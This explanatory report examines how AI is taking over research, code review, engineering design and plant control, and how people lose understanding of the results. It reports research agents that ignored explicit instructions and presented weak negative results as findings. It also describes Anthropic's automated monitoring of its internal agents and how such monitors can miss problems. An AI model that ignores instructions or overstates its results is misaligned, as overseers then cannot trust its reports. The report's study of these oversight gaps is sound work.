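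Writing code is only part of research, so in September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't used, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of a task from start to finish given a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. *AI is now building AI*, by Raj, reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, the figure mentioned earlier, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

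Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the models drew on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that letting AI evaluate AI's work is risky. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large for rating errors to explain, but the 26% could be far from the true figure.

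The definition matters more for working understanding than the exact number does. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding it. A researcher who sends an agent back three times because the test score is too low has met the definition, even if she never learns why the fourth version scored higher.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This is a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that people had needed to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

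Automation has sped up research by less than it has increased the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The fourfold gain that its staff reported in a survey is doubtful too, since METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic risk report, notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

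Code output can rise eightfold while the pace of research less than doubles, because the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall pace, as in the earlier example of the 100-day project. A company can therefore hand over nearly all of its programming to AI while its research speeds up only moderately, so the share of work done by AI has to be measured separately from the speed of research.

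Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic warned investors in the October 2026 prospectus that AI could evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control." In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic plans to have AI build its own successors and claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

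### A test on unpublished questions

Anthropic calls its supervision project open-ended. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists it among tasks that a computer can score automatically. To test an agent on research without such a score, the researchers obtained two unpublished papers from their authors, who had submitted them to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave the agent each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 for the use of Claude Opus 4.8, and further money for chips to run experiments on. The agent could search the web, but the answers weren't there yet. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

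The agents did all the engineering without help. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The two agents started with ideas close to the authors' own, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented these weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the limit on the paper's length.

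The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers for dozens of rounds of revision. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults that the human authors found later. The agents responded by adding caveats and carrying on. So a laboratory can't assume that more AI reviewers will fix a weak project, because somebody has to recognise when criticism means starting again.

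The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. They might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Repeating the test on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, gave similar results, so the failure wasn't limited to one company's model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. Given how quickly the coding figures changed, their result could soon be out of date.

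Anthropic answers that AI research seldom depends on brilliant ideas. Most of it is making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and Claude is already good at that. If so, the failure that Kirgis and colleagues found would leave people only a small part of the work. That part would be valuable, but the people doing it might know little about the experiments and code it depends on.

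### More code than people can review

At most companies that write software, a second person is supposed to understand each change before it is merged into the shared code. A developer submits the change as a "pull request", and a colleague reads it and may ask for corrections. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed what happened to this step at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company put no limit on AI spending.

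The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting with the output of coworkers in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

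The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviewers commented on 21%, down from 39%, and approved about half without comment, as before. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 in April 2026, so these percentages understate the growth in unreviewed work. At the reported rates, the number with a reviewer's comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were reviewing more than before. But the number that no second person had looked at rose from 11 to about 99. The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

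Reviewers at this company seem to have taken AI-written pull requests seriously but run out of time. Nobody decided that understanding the code no longer mattered. AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as others of similar size in the same month, and they drew slightly more comments. They also took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

In Christiano's story, people stop judging designs because the designs have become too hard. Here, people lost understanding even though an engineer could probably still have followed each change. Bodkin and colleagues expect the same order of events in AI research, where the volume of work will overwhelm people long before any single piece becomes too hard for an expert to follow.

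The port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, is a more extreme case. A port recreates existing software in another form, such as another programming language. One engineer directed this one, which came to 535,496 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. At one second per line, reading the code would have taken more than 13 hours a day. A port is unusually safe to delegate, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Even so, the engineer can't have known the new code the way people know code they wrote.

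Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, shows a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without any explicit review. About two-thirds came from contributors who didn't own the part of the code they were changing, and so were less likely to know it well. Such contributors normally wait longer for approval when people work without AI, but with AI they got it faster and with less scrutiny than even the core developers. Bodkin and colleagues found that people in leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code increased.

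### What people at the laboratories still read

Two OpenAI researchers have described the same thing in their own work. Daniel Selsam, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote that human researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of research that models drive. He wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The other, who posts as "roon", said that he and his colleagues have no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another copy has produced. He thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

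An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore." These remarks come from a few people, and programmers said similar things about tangled code long before AI. But Selsam and roon describe a deliberate way of working, which fits where their companies say they are heading. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has published a ladder of AI adoption and puts Anthropic on step 3, where people step in only for exceptions. On step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither step includes a check that a person understands the result.

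In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor examines every action before it takes effect and blocks about one in 47,000. A separate system later reviews the transcripts and flags about 100,000 a week, or one to two in every thousand, for further automated review. Of these, about 50 a week reach a person, or roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts.

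Fifty transcripts could be enough to catch a dangerous agent if the automated filters choose well. Staff also see plenty of their own agents' work in other ways. But the system looks for misbehaviour, so nothing would prompt it to escalate a transcript in which an agent correctly built something that nobody at the company could explain.

### Checking a result and understanding it

Repairing or rebuilding a system requires knowing why it works, but checking it only shows that it works on the cases somebody thought to try. Suppose AI writes a payroll program, and an accountant confirms that it calculates the right pay for 1,000 employees. If the government then changes the tax on overtime, someone has to find the rule in the program, see what else depends on it and change it without causing errors in people's pensions. The 1,000 correct payslips don't help much with that.

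The difference between checking a result and understanding it is clearest in mathematics, where a computer can check some proofs completely. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the program accepts the proof, the statement is true as written, even if no person has followed the argument. People still have to read the statement to check that it matches the claim they meant to prove.

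In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors, so people don't yet know whether those results are true. Even when a formal proof makes people nearly certain that a result is true, they may still not know why the argument works or whether the same idea would solve a related problem.

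People could eventually learn all of it, but one expert spending a week on each of the 722 manuscripts would need almost 14 years. Mathematicians can share the reading and start with the most interesting papers, and nothing breaks in the meantime. A delay in understanding software is riskier, because people start to depend on it the day it goes into use.

Companies publish a good deal about how much their agents produce but almost nothing about how well their staff understand that output. Bodkin and colleagues reviewed the measures that Anthropic and OpenAI report and found none on understanding. The closest is how often people intervene in an agent's work, but someone may intervene because they understood the code or merely because they saw it fail. Research on developers elsewhere is only beginning. A paper by He and colleagues cites a 2026 study by Martin-Lopez and others as evidence that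 AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding and their sense of owning the code. Researchers have also run experiments on people learning to program with AI.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a fairly simple, direct test of understanding called a "comprehension audit", which works like the oral examination for a doctorate. An independent auditor picks a finished piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. At least one of them must adequately answer each important question about the design, the code and how the work was done. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field lacks that knowledge. If the team fails, the company must hold back anything that depends on the work until people understand it.

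A company wouldn't need many random audits to discover that people often fail to understand the work. If they fail to understand a quarter of it, the chance that 17 audits all miss the problem is 0.75 to the 17th power, or less than 1%. If they fail to understand only 5%, the company needs 90 audits for the same confidence. Bodkin and colleagues know of no frontier AI developer or published safety regime that requires such a test for development to continue, whereas nuclear reactor operators must pass examinations before they may run a reactor.

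### Errors where reviewers don't look

Poor understanding is particularly dangerous in alignment research, because people rely on its results to judge whether the next AI system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that automating this research could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

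Their argument begins with "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is probably deciding whether an experiment shows that a model is honest. An agent trained on people's approval learns to avoid the mistakes people notice, but its training doesn't correct the mistakes they miss.

Suppose an agent's early work contains 100 obvious mistakes and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious mistakes but only 10% of the subtle ones. After review, 5 obvious mistakes and 9 subtle ones remain, so the share of mistakes that are subtle has risen from 9% to 64%. If further training removes the obvious ones, reviewers will find almost nothing wrong and may well conclude that the work has become reliable.

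Bowkis and colleagues give three more reasons to expect worse problems from AI than from human researchers. AI mistakes may not resemble the human mistakes that reviewers have learned to look for. Some AI-generated solutions may rest on arguments that people can't evaluate at all. And AI systems that share data, training methods or the same underlying model are likely to make the same errors. If three independent reviewers each overlook a flaw 20% of the time, all three will overlook it less than 1% of the time. If the reviewers are three copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three could overlook it close to 20% of the time.

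A company could then combine many individually reasonable results into a safety case that is far too confident, because it would be counting the same opinion several times. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training agents to do fuzzy tasks reliably, either by getting good behaviour to carry over from tasks people can check or by finding better ways to supervise, though they consider both difficult.

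The best available experiment only partly fits this argument about incentives. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made mistakes that were obvious to the experts who graded them, but those experts had spent months on the same questions. A safety team that asks an agent a new question won't have experts like that to consult, so it might miss such mistakes.

### Do people need to read the code?

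Many engineers would say that reading every line was never the best way to make software safe. Automated tests run a program on cases with known answers. Type systems reject whole classes of mistakes before a program can run, such as adding a customer's name to an account balance. AI reviewers can now examine every change without getting tired. When Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on past changes, written by some of the best engineers in the field, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service.

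Evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied also supports this view. While human review declined, the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. On maintenance, they cite a controlled experiment by Borg and others in which developers had no more trouble extending code that people had written with AI than code written without it.

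There is also a good precedent for relying on code that people don't read. Programmers write in languages such as Python or C, and other software translates their work into instructions for the chip. Almost nobody reads those instructions, and software is better for it. On this view, AI just adds another layer, and people will work with plain-language requests as they now work with Python.

Asking an AI for code differs from compiling a C program, because each line of C has a defined meaning that the compiler has to preserve. An engineer who understands the C program therefore understands what the chip will do. Thousands of different programs would satisfy a request such as "make checkout faster", and the choices that separate them, such as what happens when a payment fails halfway through, exist only in code that nobody has read. People could write those choices down in a precise specification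 and have a computer check the code against it. That would preserve a good deal of understanding, but it is slow, and people would have to understand the specification.

Code review finds defects, but it also spreads knowledge of the code through a team, as earlier research cited by He and colleagues has shown. An AI reviewer may be better than a person at finding defects, but when it replaces the person, one fewer colleague knows how that part of the system works. Counts of bugs or reversals don't measure that loss.

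For now, people could still recover much of this knowledge. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is about as clear as their colleagues', so an engineer with enough time could usually learn it. In an emergency, though, time is short. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. Claude tried one setting after another and found the obscure debugging option responsible in about two hours. People could still have diagnosed the fault without AI, but they would normally have needed two or three days, and the company would have had to be able to wait that long.

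## How AI takes over the design of robots, chips and machines

An engineer with enough time can read a program that AI wrote, but the shape of a machine part shows only where the metal goes, not why. People have usually asked the designer for the reasons, and when design is automated there is no human designer to ask.

### From requirement to finished part

The procedure is much the same for a robot, a chip or a bracket. People state what the machine or part must do. Software generates candidate designs, scores them in a simulation and revises the better ones, sometimes thousands of times. Then someone builds and tests the best design.

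*Machine Learning Assisted Inverse Design of Pixelated mmWave Patch Antennas* (2026) applies most of these steps to a patch antenna, a flat piece of metal that sends and receives radio signals. The method divides the patch into small squares, each either metal or empty. The antenna had to reflect no more than a tenth of the power fed into it. The researchers simulated about 10,000 different patterns and used the results to train a "surrogate", a model that predicts the simulator's output but runs much faster. The software then adjusted patterns, keeping the metal connected, until the surrogate predicted that they would meet the requirement. The researchers checked four of the resulting designs in the full simulation. The next step was to build and measure them.

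A human designer would probably start with a plain rectangle, because she knows that its length sets the antenna's frequency. If the frequency is too low, she shortens the rectangle. After a few rounds she knows which dimensions matter, how much each can vary before the antenna stops working, and which changes made it worse. The automated search produces a pattern of squares and a score. Unless someone asks for more, it leaves no record of which squares are essential, which are there by chance, or how close the antenna is to failing.

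The score can also leave out a requirement that any antenna designer would take for granted, which is that the antenna must send a signal. A device that turned all its power into heat would still meet the low-reflection requirement, because it would reflect almost nothing. The researchers plan to add efficiency and the shape of the radiated signal as targets.

*Advancing statistical learning and artificial intelligence in nanophotonics inverse design* points out that older search methods typically discarded everything they had learned once they found a design. A surrogate model keeps some of it for the next antenna, but stores it in numerical weights that people can't read as rules.

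### Robot bodies

*Efficient automatic design of robots* (Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues, 2023) describes software that designed a walking robot in less than 30 seconds on a laptop. The software starts with a flat rectangular body that has 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle in random places. It simulates about a second of movement, then works backwards through the simulation to calculate how moving each muscle, or moving or resizing each hole, would have changed the robot's speed. It makes all the changes at once and tries again. The first body barely moved, but the tenth covered half its own length per second. Across 100 runs, each starting from a different random body, the designs averaged 0.45 body lengths per second.

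People chose the material, supplied the holes and muscles, and told the software to maximise forward speed. The software repeatedly produced designs with two or three legs, though people hadn't asked for legs.

The researchers then cast one design in silicone, at a quarter of its simulated size, with air-filled bladders for muscles. To build it, they had to enlarge the holes, keep the muscles away from the edges and add stiffeners. The robot moved significantly further than a silicone copy of the random body the design started from. So the design still worked outside the simulator, though this comparison doesn't show that it reached its simulated speed. The researchers also ran the test on a layer of cornstarch to match the simulator's friction.

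More recent projects use language models to write a robot's body as code. In *RoboMoRe* (2025), people still supplied most of the design. In the prompt, they described a body with four legs and eight hinges and told the model to choose dimensions that would give the most walking distance for the least material.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Language and Physics*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 more freedom. They had it design continuum robots, which have flexible bodies that bend when motors pull on tendons, for 14 tasks such as pushing a button, gripping an object and climbing stairs. When the researchers asked only for a complete design, GPT-5 almost never produced one that was stable in the simulator. When they reported each failure and let it revise, 96% of the designs were valid. Each design cost $0.73 on average and took about nine minutes. The researchers then trained every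 robot in the same basic way, and about 27% learned to do their task. The rate ranged from 79% for pushing a button to zero for brushing a wall with controlled force.

People had specified the type of robot, the tasks, the training rewards and what counted as success. They built three of the best designs and, comparing them only by eye, found that they moved much as they had in simulation. Other designs that did well in simulation were impossible to build. Some had tendons that passed through parts of the body, and some had motors far more powerful than any real motor of that size. The simulator allowed both, but anyone with experience running cables through a robot arm would have noticed the tendon problem at once.

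Newer models need less help. In *ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026), 21 models designed robots, and the programs that control them, to push each other off a raised ring. People set the rules, the physics and the list of materials. Without feedback from the simulator, Claude Fable 5 produced a robot that passed the entry test in 91% of 250 attempts, while two of xAI's Grok models did so in 2%. The task is too different for a fair comparison with GPT-5's early failures, and these robots exist only in simulation.

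These designs do come with reasons, however, unlike the silicone walker. Each model has to explain its strategy, and many of the control programs are sets of rules with named modes such as "chase" and "flank". Claude Fable 5.1 explained that one of its robots would get a blade under the opponent and lift, shifting the opponent's weight onto the robot's front tyres, and then push the opponent towards the edge. A person can follow that explanation, so designs need not become more obscure as the AI that makes them gets better.

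But a clear explanation doesn't mean the design works. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, described its robot as a heavy, low wedge that gets under the opponent. The first five versions won two of their 15 qualifying rounds in total. The sixth kept the strategy but changed the body and the controller, and won all three of its rounds. Somebody also has to read the explanations and the code, and the control programs are up to 1,700 lines long.

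### Chips

Some of the strangest machine-made designs are in radio-frequency chips, which handle wireless signals. These chips contain tiny metal structures whose shapes guide electromagnetic waves. According to Princeton University (2025), engineers usually start from what they know about existing circuits and adapt it to new requirements. A Princeton group under Kaushik Sengupta instead uses inverse design. People specify how the structure should behave, and software searches for a layout, using a deep-learning model to predict how each candidate will perform.

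The group published its best-known results in *Nature Communications* in 2024. It had a handful of the designs manufactured, and they worked. The layouts look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said, as The Engineer reported. The software also produces faulty layouts that human designers have to correct, according to SciTechDaily.

Sengupta's point is that people have no short explanation of why a given layout works, one that would let an engineer sketch the next layout by hand. The physics of these chips is well known, and anyone with a simulator can calculate what a layout will do or what happens if one piece is missing.

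Researchers in the field treat this as a problem. *HFORD* (2026), on the design of coils for chips, criticises black-box models for lacking physical constraints and interpretability. A 2026 conference paper by the Princeton group, cited in *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026), is about designing amplifiers in styles that range from "Classical" to "Non-Intuitive". Companies could choose layouts that their engineers understand if the classical style performs nearly as well, but competition will probably favour the other styles if they perform much better.

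In commercial chip design, people still seem to do more of the work. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that AI does best in parts of the process where the problem is well structured and a reliable test can score the answer. A Berkeley researcher it quotes says there is "still a lot of human guidance". In AI research, agents are also strongest when they have a number to improve.

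Outsiders have a harder time telling how much mechanical design manufacturers hand over to AI, but laboratory results go back several years. In *Automatic design of mechanical metamaterial actuators* (2020), Bonfanti, Guerra and colleagues used software to design single pieces that turn a push in one place into a chosen movement in another. When they 3D-printed some of the designs, the pieces could be more efficient than ones people had designed.

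### When an unexplained design is dangerous

Engineers have often relied on things they couldn't explain. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of their limits in 1824. People learned what the engines could do by running them.

Testing can be enough for a part that does one job in familiar conditions. Suppose a company tests 1,000 copies of an AI-designed bracket under the loads it will meet in use, and none of them breaks. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, this would happen only about 5% of the time. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate under those loads is below 0.3%, even if nobody knows why the bracket's shape works. But the bracket could still fail in conditions that the company didn't test, such as salty air or vibration from a nearby motor at the bracket's resonant frequency.

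AI designers can have the same trouble with tests. In one version of their experiment, Tiwary and colleagues gave the models a simulated workshop where they could write their own tests. Claude Fable 5.1 built practice opponents to attack its own robot, as a good engineer would. But most models designed weaker robots in the workshop than they did with a simpler loop of feedback and revision, and none of the seven best robots came from the workshop. One reason was that robots that did well in a model's own tests sometimes didn't do well in the tournament.

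People who understand a design can also overlook conditions it will face. The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge knew a great deal about suspension bridges, but they allowed for the steady push of the wind and not for the way it could set the deck moving. In 1940, four months after the bridge opened, the wind twisted it apart. Engineers could later work out what had gone wrong and apply the lesson to bridges with quite different shapes. It is much harder to draw a general lesson from a part's failure if nobody knows what its features were for.

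A more ordinary danger is that these parts, like the payroll program in the previous section, may be hard to modify safely. If the supplier of one material closes, or a neighbouring component has to move by two millimetres, the designer of a conventional part usually knows which features she can safely change, but in a random-looking layout any feature might matter. ZME Science, a popular science site, adds that faults in chips with such layouts could be harder to trace.

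Nobody needs to modify a part that stands alone if a computer can design a new one in 30 seconds. In a larger machine, the new part also has to match the old one in ways the original requirement may not have covered, such as how much heat it gives off or how it behaves when it starts to wear out. Redesign also depends on having the software, the simulator and the requirement at hand.

### Recovering the reasons

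In some cases people can work out afterwards why a design succeeds, as Matthews and colleagues did for their walking robot. When they fixed the muscles in random places and let the software change only the shape, the average speed fell from 0.45 to 0.31 body lengths per second. When they fixed the shape and let the software move only the muscles, it fell to 0.08. Shape therefore mattered more, but the best robots needed both to change together. The researchers also found that holes tended to drift backwards or disappear while muscles drifted forwards, which left legs that slanted to the rear with muscle along their front edges.

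A human designer would have learned something close to that while designing the robot. The 99 extra runs behind it did not make the robot walk any better. They would take less than an hour of computing at the speed of the original run, but people had to plan the experiments and interpret the results.

Another approach is to make explanation part of the goal. *Robotic automation and unsupervised cluster assisted modeling* describes a robot that made and threw more than 500 paper aeroplanes and built a model of the results without human input. The researchers wanted a model that people could interpret and use both to predict how a given plane will fly and to choose a shape for a desired flight.

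Software can also search for designs with safety margins. The FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* claims that its inverse-designed devices keep working well despite small manufacturing variations. The claim is the university's own, and it concerns variation that engineers already expect.

These are simple objects. A jet engine has thousands of parts that affect each other, so explaining each part alone wouldn't explain the engine. Recovering the reasons behind a whole machine's design would be a much larger job and would need people who could judge whether the explanation was right.

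### Robots that build robots

Automated design matters more if machines can also build what they design. The industrial explosion requires robots that can do every job in making more robots, but in the research above, people still did most of the physical work. In Matthews and colleagues' study, a laptop designed the walker in less than 30 seconds, but people then poured silicone into moulds, waited 75 minutes for it to set, trimmed it with a scalpel, glued the halves together and waited another 75 minutes.

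Factories have gone further, though it's hard to tell how far. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH started production at a plant in Liuzhou with a planned capacity of 10,000 humanoid robots a year, and news reports described it as robots building robots. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) traces the claims to an announcement in which UBTECH said the robots "assist" with manufacturing, testing and storage. According to a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, *Roboty tworzą roboty. W Chinach ruszyła pierwsza taka fabryka na świecie*, humanoids unload, stack and carry components, and work with robot arms and other equipment in final assembly.

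Company officials also say robots pick up small components and install them precisely, according to Khaama Press' *China Opens Smart Factory Where Humanoid Robots Build Other Robots*. That would be a much bigger step than carrying boxes, but the claim needs independent confirmation.

Even if the officials are right, the plant carries out only the last stage of making a robot. According to Rzeczpospolita, a UBTECH vice-president told reporters that China's progress in robotics depends on local suppliers who mass-produce gears, actuators and sensors. For the plant to reproduce itself, robots would also have to run those suppliers' factories and the mines and chip plants that supply them.

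## How AI takes over the running of factories and infrastructure

A plant's temperatures, pressures and flows need correcting day and night. Automatic machinery took over most of that work decades before modern AI, so people can easily overstate how much AI has taken over since.

### The layers of industrial control

Suppose a chemical plant draws its water from a tank. A sensor measures the level and a valve lets water in. A controller compares the level with its target and moves the valve, often several times a second. Most controllers use a rule known as PID, for proportional, integral and derivative. If *e* is the gap between the target and the measured level, the controller changes the valve's opening by

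*u* = *P* · *e* + *I* · ∫*e* d*t* + *D* · d*e*/d*t*

where *P*, *I* and *D* are numbers that an engineer sets. The first term responds to the size of the gap. If *P* is 2, a level 4 points too low opens the valve 8 points further. The second term adds up past gaps, so it removes small errors that would otherwise persist. The third responds to how fast the gap is changing, which helps to prevent overshooting.

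Many plants add "advanced process control", software that predicts how several temperatures and flows will affect each other and coordinates their controllers. A separate safety system shuts the plant down if, for example, the pressure passes a fixed limit, whatever the controllers are doing. Operators in a control room watch the alarms, change the targets and take over valves that the controllers can't handle. They work through a distributed control system (DCS), the network that connects the controllers to the operators' screens. Planners decide what to make and when to stop for maintenance.

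Controllers driven by compressed air were using the PID rule by about 1940. In 1959 Texaco put a computer in control of part of its refinery at Port Arthur, Texas. People kept the work that needed more judgment, such as starting the plant, handling unusual conditions, finding faults and planning. Machine learning can do some of this work, such as spotting a failing bearing from its vibration, forecasting demand, or learning to control a process that engineers have failed to describe with equations.

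### Grades of handover

Suppose a cooling pump is wearing out. If AI only raises alarms, the operator learns that the vibration is unusual and has to work out the cause and the response herself. If AI also recommends actions, it suggests switching to the spare pump, and she makes the switch if she agrees. If AI acts with approval, it makes the switch after she presses a button to approve it. If it acts alone, she may find out afterwards from the log.

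She needs to know less at each successive grade. To respond to a bare alarm, she needs some idea of what makes pumps vibrate, but she can approve a switch just because it sounds reasonable.

The grade is also separate from the scope, since an AI may act alone but control only two valves, as in the following case.

### The ENEOS chemical plant

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, which is used to make synthetic rubber, in Yokkaichi, Japan. A distillation column there separates the butadiene from other hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid in the column has to stay close to a set level to keep the quality from dropping. ENEOS also wants to heat the column with as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. Changes in the weather and in the raw material make both harder.

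*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how ENEOS and Yokogawa automated a job that operators had been doing by hand. The operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, or nearly a hundred times a day, because PID controllers and advanced process control hadn't worked. The trade publication Control Global produced the article with support from Yokogawa, which makes the controller.

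They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually learns to favour the actions that score well. The program practised on a simulator the companies had built from plant data, so its early mistakes did no damage. If engineers couldn't explain its behaviour, or saw no clear energy saving, they trained it further. For the next six months it only recommended actions, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. After that, the companies let it move the valves itself.

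In January and February 2022, the AI controlled the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any substandard product. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it then worked through a year in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and that it used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control had. ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yoshiro Sakura, an ENEOS manager, said in 2026 that it had run for more than four years without any problem related to the model.

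ENEOS kept its existing protections, and Sakura said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limit what the AI can do, the older alarms and shutdown systems remain active, and operators can turn the AI off.

All these figures come from the two companies, but four years of routine production would be hard to fake. That record is good evidence that a learned controller can do a job that older software couldn't. It's less clear how much expert attention the controller needs. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model stayed in use after ENEOS modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. Its later customer story, *"A world's first" is now routine*, says that a new version took over in April 2022, after what seems to be the same shutdown. If changes to the plant sometimes require a new version, ENEOS also depends on people who can make one.

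Turning the AI off may also be harder than it sounds. A member of the plant's staff said in the customer story that they could just stop it and "go back to normal DCS operation", but for this column that meant someone adjusting two valves every 15 minutes. An operator who did that in 2021 could probably do it again, but one who joined in 2023 may never have done it for a whole shift. The companies' accounts don't mention operators practising it.

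### Factories without workers

A "lights-out" or "dark" factory keeps producing with nobody on the floor. *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026) finds that the convincing examples make large numbers of nearly identical things. A group of machines that produces one part for weeks can run unattended overnight, with robots loading it and sensors tracking tool wear. It becomes unreliable when the product mix changes or a single fixture drifts out of position. Workshops that make small batches rarely earn back the cost of the equipment.

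China has many of the newest examples. For *探访“黑灯工厂”*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Wu and Hong (2026) visited a machine-tool factory in Shenyang at ten at night. Driverless carts were carrying workpieces to more than ten huge machining centres, with hardly a person in sight. A manager said that one worker used to look after one or two machines and load them by hand, and that the automated line had raised productivity by 50%. But the AI they describe there raises alarms when it detects open flames or people smoking, while the machining seems to rely on more conventional automation.

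They also visited an ore-processing plant where robots inspect and clean the building around two large mills. The building may be dark, but staff run the whole process from a control centre two kilometres away. Xinhua reports that more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers use AI, but some may use it only for tasks such as writing invoices, not for running machines.

Some claims about famous factories are inconsistent. *A oscuras y sin empleados*, an article in the Argentine newspaper La Gaceta, says that Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing can make 10 million phones a year and that it makes about one every second around the clock. One a second would be more than 31 million a year.

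According to the article, technicians and software developers supervise Xiaomi's line from a control room outside the production area. At Philips' shaver factory in Drachten, in the Netherlands, nine people work with 128 robot arms, checking quality, repairing arms that fail and reprogramming the line for each new shaver. Those nine probably have most of the practical knowledge of how the line works, so losing three of them might do more harm than losing thirty assembly workers from an older factory.

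Factories still need people largely because of repairs. In the interview with Cotra and Lee, Lee guessed that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks but still need people at night because machines sometimes break. Manufacturers hope to predict breakdowns with "digital twins", computer models that receive live data from the equipment. Singh cites interviews with maintenance staff which suggest that most of these projects are still pilots or do one narrow job, such as spotting anomalies. In many of them, data flow only from the machine to a dashboard. The model can't order a repair or change a setting, so someone still has to monitor the dashboard.

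### Robots at work

According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, the number of industrial robots in operation rose by 9% in 2025 to a record 5 million, more than double the figure seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, including 354,000 in China. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Most of these robots are arms that repeat programmed movements, so the figures measure the spread of automation much better than the spread of AI.

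Humanoid robots are still rare. The federation's first count put 2025 sales for industrial and professional use at about 7,000, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Factories installed roughly 85 industrial robots for each humanoid sold. At full capacity, UBTECH's new plant would make more humanoids in a year than were sold worldwide in 2025.

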